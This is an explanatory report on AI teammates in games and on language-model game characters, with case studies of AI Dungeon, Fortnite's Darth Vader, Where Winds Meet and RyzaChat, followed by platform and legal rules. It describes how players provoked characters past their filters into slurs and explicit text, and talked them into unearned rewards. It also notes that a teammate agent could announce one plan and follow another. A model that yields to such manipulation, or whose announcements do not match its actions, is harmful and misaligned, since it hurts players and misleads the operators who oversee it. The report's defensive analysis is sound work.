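Here s is the situation in the game and a is the agent's action. The first term is what the player can expect to achieve after that action. V₀(s) is what the player could expect from the same situation with the original agent, Wukong, as a teammate. The baseline is therefore a person playing with ordinary AI teammates, not alone.

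During training, the agent became more or less likely to repeat an action according to the score

A(s, a) + α · (Δ(s, a) − Δ⁺(s))

A(s, a) is how much better the action is for the agent's original aims than its usual play in that situation. Δ⁺(s) is the average gain from helpful actions (those with a gain above zero). The researchers set α to 2.

Suppose a player can expect 5 points towards their goals with Wukong, but 8 if the agent leaves them a monster, a gain of 3. If helpful actions gain 2 on average, the second part of the score is 2 × (3 − 2) = 2. The agent should learn to leave the monster as long as doing so lowers its score on its original aims by less than 2.

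The agent trained with a fixed program that imitated strong players, not with real people. It learned to infer what its partner was trying to do from the partner's recent behaviour. Half of the training matches left out this simulated human so that the agent would not forget how to win.

### The trial with 30 players

Each of the 30 players then played 20 matches with four AI teammates, without knowing whether these were Wukong or the new agent. The opposing team was always four Wukong agents and the program that imitated people. The researchers slowed the agents' reactions to bring them closer to those of strong players.

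| Average result | Top 1%, with Wukong | Top 1%, with new agent | Top 30%, with Wukong | Top 30%, with new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Gaming experience, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
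| Overall preference, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

Players did better on all four personal goals with the new agent and liked it much more, although they won less often. Wukong's ratings also show that an agent's strength against people is a poor guide to its quality as a partner. Wukong had won 97.7% of its matches in Tencent's 2020 public test, yet the weaker group rated it below 3, the score for "close to teaming up with human teammates".

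The fall in the win rate is less certain than the rise in the ratings. If everyone played ten matches with each agent, which fits the percentages, the two groups together won 129 of 300 matches with Wukong and 115 of 300 with the new agent. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 12.5 percentage points to a rise of about 3. But the win rate also fell slightly in 10,000 simulated games, so the fall is probably real.

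Losing also cost players little money. They got $5 for each match and another $2 if they won, so a 4.7-point drop in the win rate cost them about nine cents a match. People might feel differently if each loss lowered their ladder rating.

The ratings probably exaggerate the new agent's advantage somewhat. The consent form told players that their AI teammates would help them achieve their individual goals, and the instructions explained those goals. Players could therefore have marked Wukong down for not giving the promised help. Gao and colleagues could have avoided this by describing the agents only as two different teammates.

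They also tested having the agent help its partner only when its own estimate of how well the match is going exceeds a threshold, and play to win otherwise. In simulation, raising the threshold led to more wins and less progress on personal goals. A studio could adjust the threshold without retraining the agent, or let players set it.

### Teammates that announce their plans

Players in that trial had to work out what their teammates were doing by watching them. A year earlier, much the same team had built agents that could announce their own plans and respond to those of human players. The agents in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) communicated through the signals that Honor of Kings players already send by dragging a button onto a small map.

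The system turned each signal into a command with three parts: one of 144 areas on the map, something to do there, and a time limit. For example, a command could be to go to the dragon and attack it until it is dead. The limit was always 20 seconds, because people completed about 80% of such plans in that time. The agents sent commands in the same form. Every 20 seconds, each agent estimated which available command, including its own, would be most valuable and carried it out.

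The researchers compared this agent with one that ignored other people's commands and one that picked a command at random. Again, 15 players from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30% took part without knowing which type of agent they were playing with. Each participant played 20 matches as the only person on the team, and the stronger players also played on teams with two or three people.

| Human–agent team | Ignores commands | Picks at random | Picks the most valuable |
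|---|---|---|---|
| One top-30% player, four agents | 23% | 5% | 37% |
| One top-1% player, four agents | 42% | 28% | 54% |
| Two top-1% players, three agents | 26% | 18% | 39% |
| Three top-1% players, two agents | 8% | 3% | 18% |

These are win rates against a fixed team of agents. Communication raised the win rate in every kind of team, and players also rated the communicating agent highest, so enjoying the match and winning it didn't conflict here. With equal numbers of matches for each type, the two groups in which one person played with four agents would together have won 13 percentage points more often with the communicating agent than with the agent that ignored them, plus or minus about 9.5 points.

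An agent that followed commands at random did worse than one that ignored them all, so a good teammate must be able to refuse bad commands. The best agent followed 73% of commands from the top 1% of players and 61% of those from the top 30%. If a studio wants players to be able to stop an agent that can refuse commands, it should add a separate command that the agent always obeys.

The announcements make the agent easier to follow, but it may not do what it announces. One part of the system learned to send signals like those people send, while another controlled the agent's actions. The agent could announce one plan and then follow a player's instead. Even when it accepted a command to attack the dragon, it had learned only to go there and then choose its own actions. Each command names a place and lasts 20 seconds, so a studio could automatically check how often the agent went where it had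 said it would. This would be much easier than checking Cicero's free-form messages in Diplomacy.

### Commercial teammates since 2025

Studios have since released or demonstrated teammates that people can talk to. In March 2025, the Chinese company NetEase added one to the PC version of Naraka: Bladepoint Mobile, a fighting game for up to 40 players. According to NVIDIA's announcement, the teammate fights alongside the player, finds and swaps equipment, and suggests skills to unlock. It was available only in Free Training. The announcement includes no test results.

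Ubisoft's Teammates is a research prototype of a shooting game. The player gives spoken orders to two armed companions, Sofia and Pablo, and can ask an assistant called Jaspar for help. In the opening scene, the player has no weapon and must tell the companions where to take cover and whom to attack. Ubisoft (2025) reported that a few hundred people had played the prototype in a closed test.

GamesBeat's *Ubisoft’s ‘Teammates’ demo showcases the future of AI NPCs* (2025) describes several faults a reporter found while spending more than an hour with the prototype. Replies sometimes took a couple of seconds. When the reporter asked how to heal, Jaspar gave directions to health packs that did not exist. The characters also missed things that nobody had described to them in text, and Jaspar could not read some graffiti on a wall. Sofia and Pablo used hand-written action trees, with a language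 model filling in what the player wanted, while Jaspar relied on a language model alone, which may explain the invented health packs.

Ubisoft paid for the reporter's travel and hotel, which makes the criticisms more credible than the praise. Engadget's *Ubisoft made a prototype game with voice-controlled AI teammates* adds that the characters seemed too talkative and that Ubisoft was trying out a choice of personalities. After feedback from players, the team also added AI-written achievements, which do not fix any of these faults. Ubisoft does not intend to release the prototype but plans to use what it learns in other games.

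KRAFTON's PUBG Ally has had the largest test. After testers' rankings contradicted KRAFTON's own score, the company repeatedly adjusted the score's weights to fit what the testers valued, according to Inven Global. This made the score a better guide to what people like, but KRAFTON can no longer use it to check independently whether people like the right things.

The public beta ran from 17 June to 1 July 2026. A reviewer for AllThings.How found that the teammate, Ella, stood by without shooting while an enemy fired at point-blank range, though one person's experience cannot show how often this happened. Ella also refused to talk about anything except the match. The reviewer thought this made her dull company, but it looks like a deliberate limit, and a reasonable one for a character that strangers can talk to.

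KRAFTON has since said that it wants a partner people enjoy. Its head of game AI research told reporters in July that players dislike bots that are too good, according to 곽 (2026), in *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"*. Two weeks later its chief executive told investors that the reaction to Ally had been positive and that an upgraded version was in development. KRAFTON was still considering whether to make Ally a lasting product and whether it could charge for it, according to 문 (2026), in *크래프톤 "펍지 엘라이, 긍정적 반응 얻어…업그레이드 버전 개발 중"*. The chief executive gave no satisfaction figures in that report. A company researcher was due to present lessons from the live test in November, according to AI and Games Conference's *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026).

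### What player surveys can miss

People may enjoy an AI teammate at first because it is new. Players in the 2024 Honor of Kings trial spent three to seven hours with the agents, and Ally's public beta lasted two weeks. Average ratings over such short periods can hide a decline in enjoyment. A studio could check for this by comparing each person's first and last ratings, or by counting how many people still choose the teammate after three months.

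The people who answer may also be unusual. Ally's beta required an NVIDIA GeForce RTX graphics card with at least 8 GB of memory, according to tbreak's *PUBG's New AI Teammate Is Live*, and players had to seek out a special mode. Those who dislike a teammate may leave without filling in a survey. Suppose 60% of players like it, and half of them respond, but only a fifth of the others do. Then 79% of respondents will say they like it. Tencent avoided this problem by recruiting players and paying them for every match, though its 30 experienced volunteers are still not typical of the public.

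Satisfaction can also be mistaken for benefit. OpenAI's testers said they had learned from their AI teammates, but nobody seems to have measured whether they played better afterwards. The human-gain agent raised people's MVP scores partly by giving things up for them, so players could mistakenly believe they had improved. The researchers could have checked by having everyone play with human teammates before and after the trial. Enjoyment is a good enough reason to play a game, but a studio that advertises its AI teammate as a way to improve should test that claim directly.

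The biggest gap in this evidence is how agents affect other people in the match. In the human-gain trial, each match had only one human player, so no other person lost out when the agents gave that player monsters and kills. On a team with two people, an agent that helps one of them could take resources from the other and make both more likely to lose, and the person it helps might still give it the highest rating.

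Commercial tests have mostly avoided the problem by keeping AI teammates away from people who did not choose them. In Ally's beta, the opponents were other pairs of one person and one AI, according to TechRadar (2026). This was fair to everyone, but it means the beta cannot show how ordinary teams would feel about facing such a pair. AI teammates in ranked play could lead to complaints about cheating, according to PC Gamer's *PUBG teammates not good enough?*. Before allowing them in ranked play, a studio would need to survey opponents and human teammates as well as the agent's partner, and check whether any of them quit more matches or find it harder to get a human partner.

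## Language-model characters: incidents and how studios responded

KRAFTON's AI teammate Ella would talk only about the match. Other studios have given language models much more freedom, and players have quickly got them to say or do things their operators did not want. Four cases from 2021 to 2026 show how differently operators have responded.

### AI Dungeon: a game with no script

AI Dungeon is a text adventure that the Utah startup Latitude launched in December 2019. The player types what their character does, and a language model writes what happens next. The game had a million players within six weeks. Latitude co-founder Nick Walton told Utah Business that developers of traditional games have to program every possibility, whereas with AI "you start out with everything possible" and have to add constraints.

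In July 2020, Latitude began using GPT-3, a more powerful model from OpenAI. OpenAI required most of its customers, but not Latitude, to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

Many players wrote sexual stories, and some of these involved children. From the game's early months, people also posted online that it sometimes put children into sexual scenes unprompted. Latitude had added an optional safe mode that blocked suggestions containing certain words, but some players noticed that this improved the erotic writing because the model used more euphemisms.

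The two companies gave different accounts of how they discovered the problem. In a later apology, *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude said it had noticed in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories and had raised the matter with OpenAI. OpenAI told Wired that its new monitoring system had revealed the problem and that it had asked Latitude to act immediately. Both accounts could be true, since Latitude was describing published stories and OpenAI could monitor what passed through its model. Players had already been posting about the problem for more than a year.

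### A rushed filter and its mistakes

Latitude could adopt OpenAI's filters, which would have blocked the fantasy violence common in adventure games, or build its own very quickly. It built its own, believing OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down. On 26 April 2021 it switched on a test version without telling players and explained the change in a blog post the next day.

The filter often made mistakes. It flagged an "8-year-old laptop", and one player told Vice that it had blocked scenes in which a mother hugged her children goodbye before work (*Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*). Players also posted examples of text that it wrongly allowed.

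When the offence is rare, even a fairly accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 stories in 100,000 break the rule, and that the filter catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the innocent stories, which is 999. The share of flags that are correct is then

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

A filter like this can still be useful if a flag only makes the model try a different continuation. But Latitude's first version automatically banned some players, including some who had done nothing wrong, and staff read private stories that the filter had flagged.

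Walton told Vice that people looked only at the "very few cases" that broke the rules, but someone has to read a flagged story to find out whether it breaks them. Latitude said its moderators would stop reading if the flag looked wrong but might otherwise look through the player's other stories.

Players had good reason to care about privacy, because around the same time someone found a security flaw that exposed every story in the game. That person analysed a sample of 188,000 stories from four days in April. According to Wired, 31% contained words suggesting they were sexually explicit. That figure includes sexual stories about adults, so it does not show how many broke the rule.

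Users quickly turned against the game. Utah Business reported that its rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, had fallen to 2.6. Within days, more than 6,000 people joined the chat server of a new rival, NovelAI, which did not yet have a product to test. NovelAI used an open-source model outside OpenAI's oversight. Latitude's clumsy attempt to control what people wrote may therefore have driven some users to a service with fewer controls, though many who joined the server may never have switched.

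### What Latitude changed

Latitude stopped reading private stories in August 2021. It also agreed with OpenAI that when a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send the request to Latitude's own models instead of blocking it. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* notes that these models were slower. The arrangement let people keep playing, but it sent the flagged requests to models that OpenAI did not control. Latitude's narrower ban on sexual content involving minors still applied.

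According to the apology, part of the fault also lay in the training data. Players had found unsafe material in the text Latitude used to adapt the model to adventure stories. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's underlying model had learned from unsafe material too. As a result, Latitude had banned some players for text that the AI wrote. An operator that punishes people for what a shared story contains needs to record who wrote each part, and even then a player's innocent sentence may lead the model to write a bad continuation.

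Latitude later shifted its attention from the players to the model. The game now generates several possible replies to each input, so if one fails the filter, the player can get another. Latitude says that if none passes, the player gets an explanation and some ways to continue. The company has also changed its main supplier and no longer depends on a single one. Using several suppliers protects the game from a sudden shutdown, but it also makes it harder for a supplier to insist on a change, as OpenAI did in 2021.

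Latitude still filters sexual content involving minors, but its *What are the AI Safety Settings?* warns that the filter is not always accurate. Staff do not read unpublished stories unless a player gives permission, for example when asking for support. This balances privacy and safety much better than Latitude's approach in April 2021, though the company now has fewer ways to find harmful private stories that the filter misses.

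### Darth Vader's first morning in Fortnite

Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to Fortnite on 16 May 2025. Players who defeated him in a match could recruit him as an ally and talk to him. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies, and ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 turned them into speech in the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones. Jones's family had approved the project.

Epic had three safeguards against bad replies, according to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*. Gemini came with adjustable safety settings. Epic added system instructions, which told the model how to behave as Vader, and filters meant to stop replies that broke Fortnite's rules or could harm players. Someone who examined the game's code found bans on subjects including sexual language, politics and negative remarks about people's bodies. Epic said its employees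 and outside experts had "rigorously tested" the restrictions, according to Fast Feed's *'Fortnite' Players Are Already Making AI Darth Vader Swear*.

Children also needed a parent's permission to talk to Vader. If a player repeatedly tried to make him break the rules, he left their squad, and they could not recruit him again in that session.

PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* gives a timeline of the first morning in US Eastern time. The update went live at 7:00. By 8:30 people were sharing a clip in which Vader scolded a streamer for swearing and repeated the swear word. About 40 minutes later, another clip appeared to show him using a homophobic slur. Epic announced a hotfix at 11:19.

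Epic said it fixed the swearing within 30 minutes, but it announced the fix almost three hours after the first clip appeared. The fix may have gone out long before the announcement, or Epic may have counted from when its staff saw the clip. Even three hours is fast compared with the months Turn 10 took to repair Forza's Drivatars. Epic could move quickly because it did not have to retrain anything.

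Epic seems to have learned about these failures at least partly from social media, where Fortnite's official account replied to individual clips. According to Epic Games, reporting Vader through the game took six steps, which is a lot in the middle of a match. Disney, which owns Star Wars, said Epic did not store audio or transcripts of the conversations. This protected players, many of them children, from the kind of intrusion that angered AI Dungeon's users. But it also meant Epic could not search old conversations to see how often a fault had occurred, or replay them to test a fix.

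### A fix for a word and a fix for a behaviour

Epic did not explain exactly what its hotfixes changed. Kotaku described the first as removing expletives from Vader's vocabulary and reported that players then found other ways to make him say slurs.

Blocking a word is fairly easy. The software checks each reply against a list before the voice model reads it aloud, and rejects or changes any reply that contains a match. Because the rule is exact, a developer can test it in minutes. But Epic wanted to prevent replies that offended players, and there are endless ways to offend someone, many of which use only ordinary words.

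| What Vader said | Would a list of banned words catch it? |
|---|---|
| A swear word, repeated while scolding a player for using it | Yes |
| A slur that also has a harmless meaning | Only by blocking the harmless meaning too |
| An innocent-looking name that sounds obscene when spoken | Not from its spelling |
| A suggestion that a player's poor performance meant they were adopted | No |
| Agreement that an officially licensed Jeep in the game had little purpose | No |

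The swearing clip also shows why instructions alone are unreliable. Vader objected to bad language, presumably in line with his instructions, but repeated it as he did so. To judge a reply properly, a system has to consider what its words mean in the conversation and how they will sound. A second language model can do some of this, but it will also make mistakes, and every extra check delays the reply.

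Developers can therefore confirm that they have blocked a word, but they can only estimate how well they have prevented a behaviour. Similarly, KataGo's exact rule about passing held up, but its training against ring attacks did not. Developers need to test the character with a large and varied set of attempts to provoke the behaviour, and they should rerun the whole set after every change. They should also test ordinary conversations, because the character may otherwise refuse to answer innocent questions.

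Several layers of protection help less than their number implies. Suppose that each of three layers misses one bad reply in 20. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss

0.05³ = 1 in 8,000

If players made a million attempts to get a bad reply, about 125 would still succeed, and a single clip can embarrass a company. The true number would probably be higher because the layers tend to miss the same things. For example, an insult made of harmless words may pass all three. Making Vader leave the squad limited how often one person could try, but not how many people could try or copy a successful method.

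Epic kept Vader in the game after the first fixes, which seems reasonable. Most of the clips were more embarrassing than dangerous, and players could avoid talking to him. The case for withdrawing him would have been stronger if, for example, he had given children advice about self-harm, because hearing it even once could be dangerous.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the voice itself. On 19 May 2025 it filed an unfair labour practice charge against Epic's subsidiary Llama Productions, alleging that the company had replaced performers' work with AI without giving notice or bargaining over terms. The union supported the right of actors and their estates to license digital copies, but wanted to protect the people who had previously imitated Vader's voice in games. It reportedly withdrew the charge in July, after its members ratified a new contract with game companies. Gaming Amigos'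 *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) relied on social media posts for its account of the withdrawal, which neither side had confirmed.

### Where Winds Meet: talking a character into a reward

Where Winds Meet is an online role-playing game set in medieval China, made by Everstone Studio and published by NetEase. Soon after its November 2025 release on the PC store Steam, around 190,000 people were playing it there at once, according to PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs*. Players can talk to some of its characters by typing or speaking. If the conversation goes well, the character becomes a friend and occasionally sends gifts.

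Some players told the characters absurd stories for fun. One convinced a guard that he was the father of their child. PC Gamer's reporter had not seen any character use a slur.

Other players reported that they could get the rewards without doing what a character had asked. PCGamesN described two methods that players had shared on Reddit. Some kept the conversation going without really answering, until the character thanked them and ended it. Others said that they had completed the task. Nobody seems to have measured how often these methods worked.

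Spilled's *Players use Metal Gear Solid dialogue trick to farm rewards* explains that the language model judged whether a conversation had succeeded without checking whether the player had completed the objective. A model that receives only text cannot tell whether a statement about the game is true. Believing the player may even be good acting for a character in a story, but it becomes a fault when the game gives out rewards based on that belief.

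Neither PCGamesN nor Spilled reported a response from the studio, so it is unclear when Everstone learned of the trick or whether the studio changed anything. It may have decided the problem was too small to fix. According to Spilled, the trick affected only optional conversations with minor rewards. All Things How took the effects more seriously, because conversations could change a player's reputation and weekly rewards, freeze the chat, or start a fight.

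### Harmful speech and unauthorised actions

Vader's main failures were harmful speech, which does damage as soon as someone hears it. The characters in Where Winds Meet took unauthorised actions, changing the game in ways the player had not earned. These failures need different safeguards, because a filter for offensive language would not block a polite lie about finding a treasure chest, and a check on the player's inventory would not stop an insult.

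Unauthorised actions are usually easier to prevent, because the game already keeps records of the relevant facts. The remedy is to let the language model handle the conversation and let ordinary code decide the rewards. Suppose that a character asks for a treasure chest:

1. The player says they have found it.
2. The model interprets this as a claim that the task is complete and passes the claim to the game's code. It has no power to grant the reward itself.
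3. The code checks whether the chest is in the player's inventory and whether they have already had the reward.
4. If both checks pass, the code takes the chest and gives the reward. Otherwise the task stays open.
5. The code tells the model the result, and the model writes a suitable reply.

A player might still persuade the character to thank them for a nonexistent chest, but would not get a gift for it. The action trees in Ubisoft's Teammates prototype limited its companions in a similar way.

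This design works less well when the task is the conversation itself, as in All Things How's example of coaching a swordsman who hates himself into believing that someone could love him. There is no item to check, so a model has to judge whether the player succeeded, and players can mislead it. The studio can still use code to cap the reward for a successful conversation, for instance at one small gift per character per week. If Everstone deliberately kept these rewards minor, that was a sensible way to limit the damage.

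Actions are also easier to detect and undo than speech. A studio can compare the rewards it has given with the tasks players have completed and take back any that do not match, but it cannot take back a slur that a player has already heard. This difference will matter to more developers now that Epic has opened its technology to people who build their own games inside Fortnite. Palumbo reports in *Fortnite UEFN Gets AI-Powered NPC Conversations* that their characters can influence gameplay as well as talk.

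### RyzaChat: a warning to players

RyzaChat is a phone game in which players talk to Ryza, the heroine of several games in the Japanese role-playing series Atelier. It has a story mode and a chat mode. Its developer, Spiral AI, released it in Japan in August 2026, and players soon used prompt injection to get replies that the game would normally block. Some of these replies were sexually explicit or harmful, and others were only out of character.

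Examples had spread on social media by the time Spiral AI confirmed the problem in a public statement. Zotomayor (2026), in *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players*, reported on 28 August that the company had cited Article 8 of its terms of service, which forbids players to get around technical restrictions or use the generated messages for obscene purposes. Spiral AI asked people to reread the terms and said it would work with the authorities in serious cases. The statement also covered players who had extracted pictures and voice clips from the game's files, and the company denied making certain images of Ryza circulating online.

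A warning is quick to issue and may discourage people who did not realise they were breaking a rule. It also gives the company grounds to close an account. But it does not make the model harder to manipulate, and people who enjoy breaking a character are unlikely to stop because the terms forbid it. A warning also assumes that the player is at fault, but AI Dungeon's model sometimes produced forbidden material unprompted.

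Spiral AI went further a month later, announcing that an October update would restrict what players could enter, "to protect the integrity of the character and series" (Zotomayor, 2026, *Atelier Ryza AI chatbot game developer to place restrictions on user inputs*). It is unclear how well the restrictions have worked.

Restrictions on input can stop a known trick before it reaches the model, but players can reword the trick, and the restrictions may also block innocent messages that resemble it. A check on the model's replies does not depend on how the player obtained them. A studio would do best to use both, relying mainly on the reply check when the aim is to keep explicit text off the screen. Spiral AI plans versions in several languages, including English, Hindi and Indonesian. It will need to test its restrictions separately in each, because a filter that works well in Japanese may miss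 the same content in Hindi.

None of the four operators appears to have withdrawn its AI because of these incidents. Latitude came closest when it disabled the feature that let players read one another's stories. Studios should use partial withdrawals like this more often, since they can switch off free conversation, or limit it to adults, while leaving the rest of the game running.

### Why viral clips give no failure rate

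These incidents show that certain failures were possible, but not how common they were. Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of conversations, which none of these operators seems to have published. For example, 20 offensive clips of Vader would look the same to a viewer whether they came from 20,000 conversations (one failure in 1,000) or 20 million (one in a million).

The clips are not a fair sample either. People share the funniest and most shocking replies, many of which came from deliberate attempts to provoke the character. Some clips may not be genuine. GamesRadar+ (2025) could not tell how players had produced the homophobic slur or whether someone had edited the recording. Other failures rarely become public because the conversation is private, the player is embarrassed, or the player wants to keep a useful trick secret. Clips therefore probably exaggerate how often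 characters say offensive things in ordinary play and may understate how often players get rewards they have not earned.

A studio could get a much better estimate by reviewing a random sample of conversations. If reviewers found no serious failures in n conversations, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below

3 / n

With 3,000 conversations, that limit is 0.1%, which would still allow up to 1,000 failures in a million conversations, so a studio with a very popular character would need a much larger sample. The studio should also report deliberate attacks separately from ordinary play, because the overall failure rate could be low even if everyone who tried to break the character succeeded.

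To do this, the studio would have to keep some conversations, which Epic said it did not do. The studio could ask adult players for permission to record a few, much as Latitude now makes data collection for its models optional. Players who agree may behave better than those who refuse, so the studio would also need to pay testers to try to get the character to say things it shouldn't.

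## Platform rules and laws for language-model characters

Epic ran Fortnite's Darth Vader itself, so it could correct him for every player at once. Since 30 July 2026, people who build their own games inside Fortnite have been able to publish talking characters too. The rules that platforms and lawmakers have written for such characters show what they expect to go wrong and who they expect to prevent it. This section compares those rules by applying them to a tavern keeper in a fantasy game who will talk with players about anything.

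### From one studio character to many creators' characters

Fortnite creators build islands, which are self-contained games that other people can visit. In *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026), Epic Games announced a system for adding talking characters to islands. The creator writes the character's prompt and chooses a voice, and Epic supplies the language model and safety filters. At first creators could only experiment with the system, but Epic's *Fortnite Ecosystem v41.30* confirms that they can now publish the results.

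Epic could test Vader's instructions before release, but it now depends on many creators to write sensible ones, and some of these may not exist until someone is playing. According to Epic's guide for creators, they can add or remove prompts during a game, for example to change a character's personality. Someone who checked only the tavern keeper's opening prompt could therefore miss later instructions.

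Epic Games still controls the parts that all the characters share. In April it named Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, running in Google's cloud, as the language model. By November it described the models as self-hosted, which should give it more control over when they change. A new model can make every character respond differently to the same prompt, so creators need to retest their characters after a change of model, even if they haven't edited them.

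Epic has been more protective of its own characters. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) introduced ready-made voices and personalities for 36 of them. Creators cannot edit 17 of these, including the banana character Peely, and they cannot use conversations on islands built around outside brands. Neither restriction applies to an original character, such as a tavern keeper.

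### What creators may not build

Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) tell creators that "your island is your responsibility". Rule 1.22 forbids them to design a character that gives medical or mental health guidance or plays a date, romantic partner or other intimate companion. Creators also may not try to bypass Epic's safety systems. Penalties go up to an account ban.

The tavern keeper would break an older rule even without saying anything controversial, because Fortnite islands may not refer to alcohol in any form. The creator could have the keeper serve soup instead. Another rule forbids islands to request personal information, so the keeper should not ask players for their real names or where they live. A language model might well generate such questions as friendly conversation, so the creator would need to instruct it not to.

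The ban on mental health guidance covers what a creator designs, but a player can still bring up their depression with a character designed for something else, such as a soup seller. Epic handles this through its own filters. If a player expresses thoughts of self-harm, the character is supposed to direct them to professional help. This is sensible, since few creators are qualified to write that response and a mistake could be serious, but it also means that creators cannot fix the response if it fails.

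Rule 1.22 does not cover players talking a character into giving them something they have not earned, as they did in Where Winds Meet. Epic even suggests a character who opens a city's gates to players who convince it they are worthy. The creator can have the island's code check the player's level before the gates open. Epic can reasonably leave this to creators, because a player who gets in without earning it does little harm.

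### Children and their conversations

Parents can choose whether a child may speak or write to AI features in Epic's games. If the child has a Cabined Account, Epic's restricted account for children, a parent must finish setting it up before the child can get permission. Epic also sets age limits on chat with other people, and children under 10 can chat only with friends, even if a parent would allow more. Epic's parental controls list no such limit for AI characters, so an eight-year-old could apparently get permission to talk to an AI character but not to a human player who isn't a friend.

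This makes some sense, because a character inside a game cannot arrange to meet a child and Epic filters what it says. But a parent has to make one decision about AI features without knowing which of many creators' characters the child will talk to. Parents can also block islands above a chosen age rating, which helps only if the rating reflects what the character might say.

Roblox, a platform on which people build and play one another's games, is stricter about age. Games that include extended interactions with AI must carry a Restricted label, which closes them to anyone under 18. Roblox gives the example of a character that can refer back to earlier conversations after the player reloads the game. A tavern keeper who remembered a player's earlier visits would therefore probably be limited to adults on Roblox. In Fortnite, where a character's conversation clears after each round, the tavern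 keeper could talk to children whose parents agreed.

Roblox also requires a notice, at the start and throughout the session, that the player is talking to an AI. If the player asks for medical or professional advice, the game must direct them to an authoritative source. Epic handles the notice through its standard interface, which marks AI characters and shows when a player is talking to one.

Epic says it does not store players' audio or use it to train models. When a player reports a character, Epic receives a text log of the conversation and uses it to improve the safeguards. It keeps no other transcripts. Reported logs give Epic real failures to test its fixes against, but like viral clips, they don't show how often characters fail, and faults that a young child does not recognise will go unreported.

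### Steam leaves the safeguards to developers

Valve runs Steam, the PC store that sells Where Winds Meet, but does not supply the language models in the games it sells. Valve's *Content Survey*, which developers complete before release, separates material made with AI during development from material that AI generates during play. For material generated during play, developers must describe the guardrails they use to stop the AI from producing illegal content.

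Valve refuses to sell games on Steam that generate adults-only sexual content live, even if they have guardrails, although it allows such content when developers have made it in advance. Its reasons are the legal risk and the risk to customers. Valve's staff can examine finished scenes, but not every scene a model might produce. A language-model tavern keeper in a Steam game could discuss politics but would have to refuse explicit sexual role-play.

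Valve revised its disclosure form in January 2026. According to PCGamesN's *Valve's new Steam AI disclosure cares about what you actually see*, developers no longer need to focus on tools that only make their work more efficient, such as coding assistants. For content generated during play, Valve holds developers responsible for protecting players from "inappropriate and illegal content" and warns that it will remove games that fail to do so. "Inappropriate" covers much more than "illegal". For example, an AI tavern keeper who insulted a player's weight would probably break no law, but the game could still violate the form's wording.

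Players can report a game's output through a button in the Steam overlay, a menu that opens on top of the game. PC Gamer describes the button as a way to report illegal content from live AI, while PCGamesN's account of the new form also mentions inappropriate and copyright-infringing content. Steam and Fortnite divide the work as follows:

| Task | Fortnite island | Game on Steam |
|---|---|---|
| Write the character | Creator | Developer |
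| Choose the language model | Epic | Developer |
| Filter its replies | Epic | Developer, perhaps using the supplier's tools |
| Receive reports made through the platform | Epic | Valve |
| Penalise violations | Epic | Valve |

Epic can respond to a report by changing the filter for every island. Valve can remove a game, but it has to rely on the developer to fix it. Developers may in turn rely on a model supplier that appears in neither platform's agreement with players. Suppliers can still impose conditions through their own contracts, as OpenAI did when it pressed Latitude to act on AI Dungeon.

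### What a review before release can catch

Valve said on 3 November 2026 that its reviewers check whether developers have properly disclosed AI use, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). Developers must now run a build on Steam for at least five minutes before Valve will review it. Harper (2026), in *Valve Forces Steam Devs To Play Their Own Games*, presents the rule as a measure against carelessly made AI games, and the rule should catch some that fail to start.

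Five minutes is far too short to test a talking character. Suppose that the tavern keeper gives one unacceptable reply in 1,000 and that a tester hears 20 replies. The chance of hearing at least one bad reply is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

A reviewer who deliberately provoked the keeper would do better, but Valve's survey sets no standard test and no acceptable failure rate. The character can also change after approval, because a developer who runs the language model on its own server may be able to replace it without sending Valve a new build. To report the change, the developer has to contact Steam Support to update its survey answers, and Valve could easily miss a change that goes unreported.

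Steam shows much of each disclosure on the game's store page. Tim Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, objects that such labels hurt developers and will become meaningless because nearly all games will involve AI. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) gives his second point some support, reporting that almost half of October's new games disclosed AI-generated content, up from 1.7% in January 2024. A buyer learns little from a label that covers both a painted background and a character whose dialogue is generated during play. But that is a reason to show live generation separately, since it carries risks that a finished picture does not.

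### California's exemption for video games

California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), in force since 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. As enacted, the law exempts a bot in a video game only if it meets all of these conditions:

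1. It is a feature of the game.
2. Its replies are limited to ones related to the game.
3. It cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct.
4. It cannot maintain a dialogue on other topics unrelated to the game.

The tavern keeper does not meet the last three conditions. PUBG's Ella, who would talk only about the match, comes much closer to fitting the exemption. Studios therefore have to weigh livelier conversation against additional legal duties.

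A keeper that loses the exemption is not automatically a companion chatbot, because it must still meet the main definition. It is hard to argue that a keeper sustains a relationship if it retains nothing about players after each round, but one that asks a lonely player every evening how their day went fits the definition well. The creator of a Fortnite island might produce something like the second kind by saving facts about a player and adding them to the prompt on the next visit.

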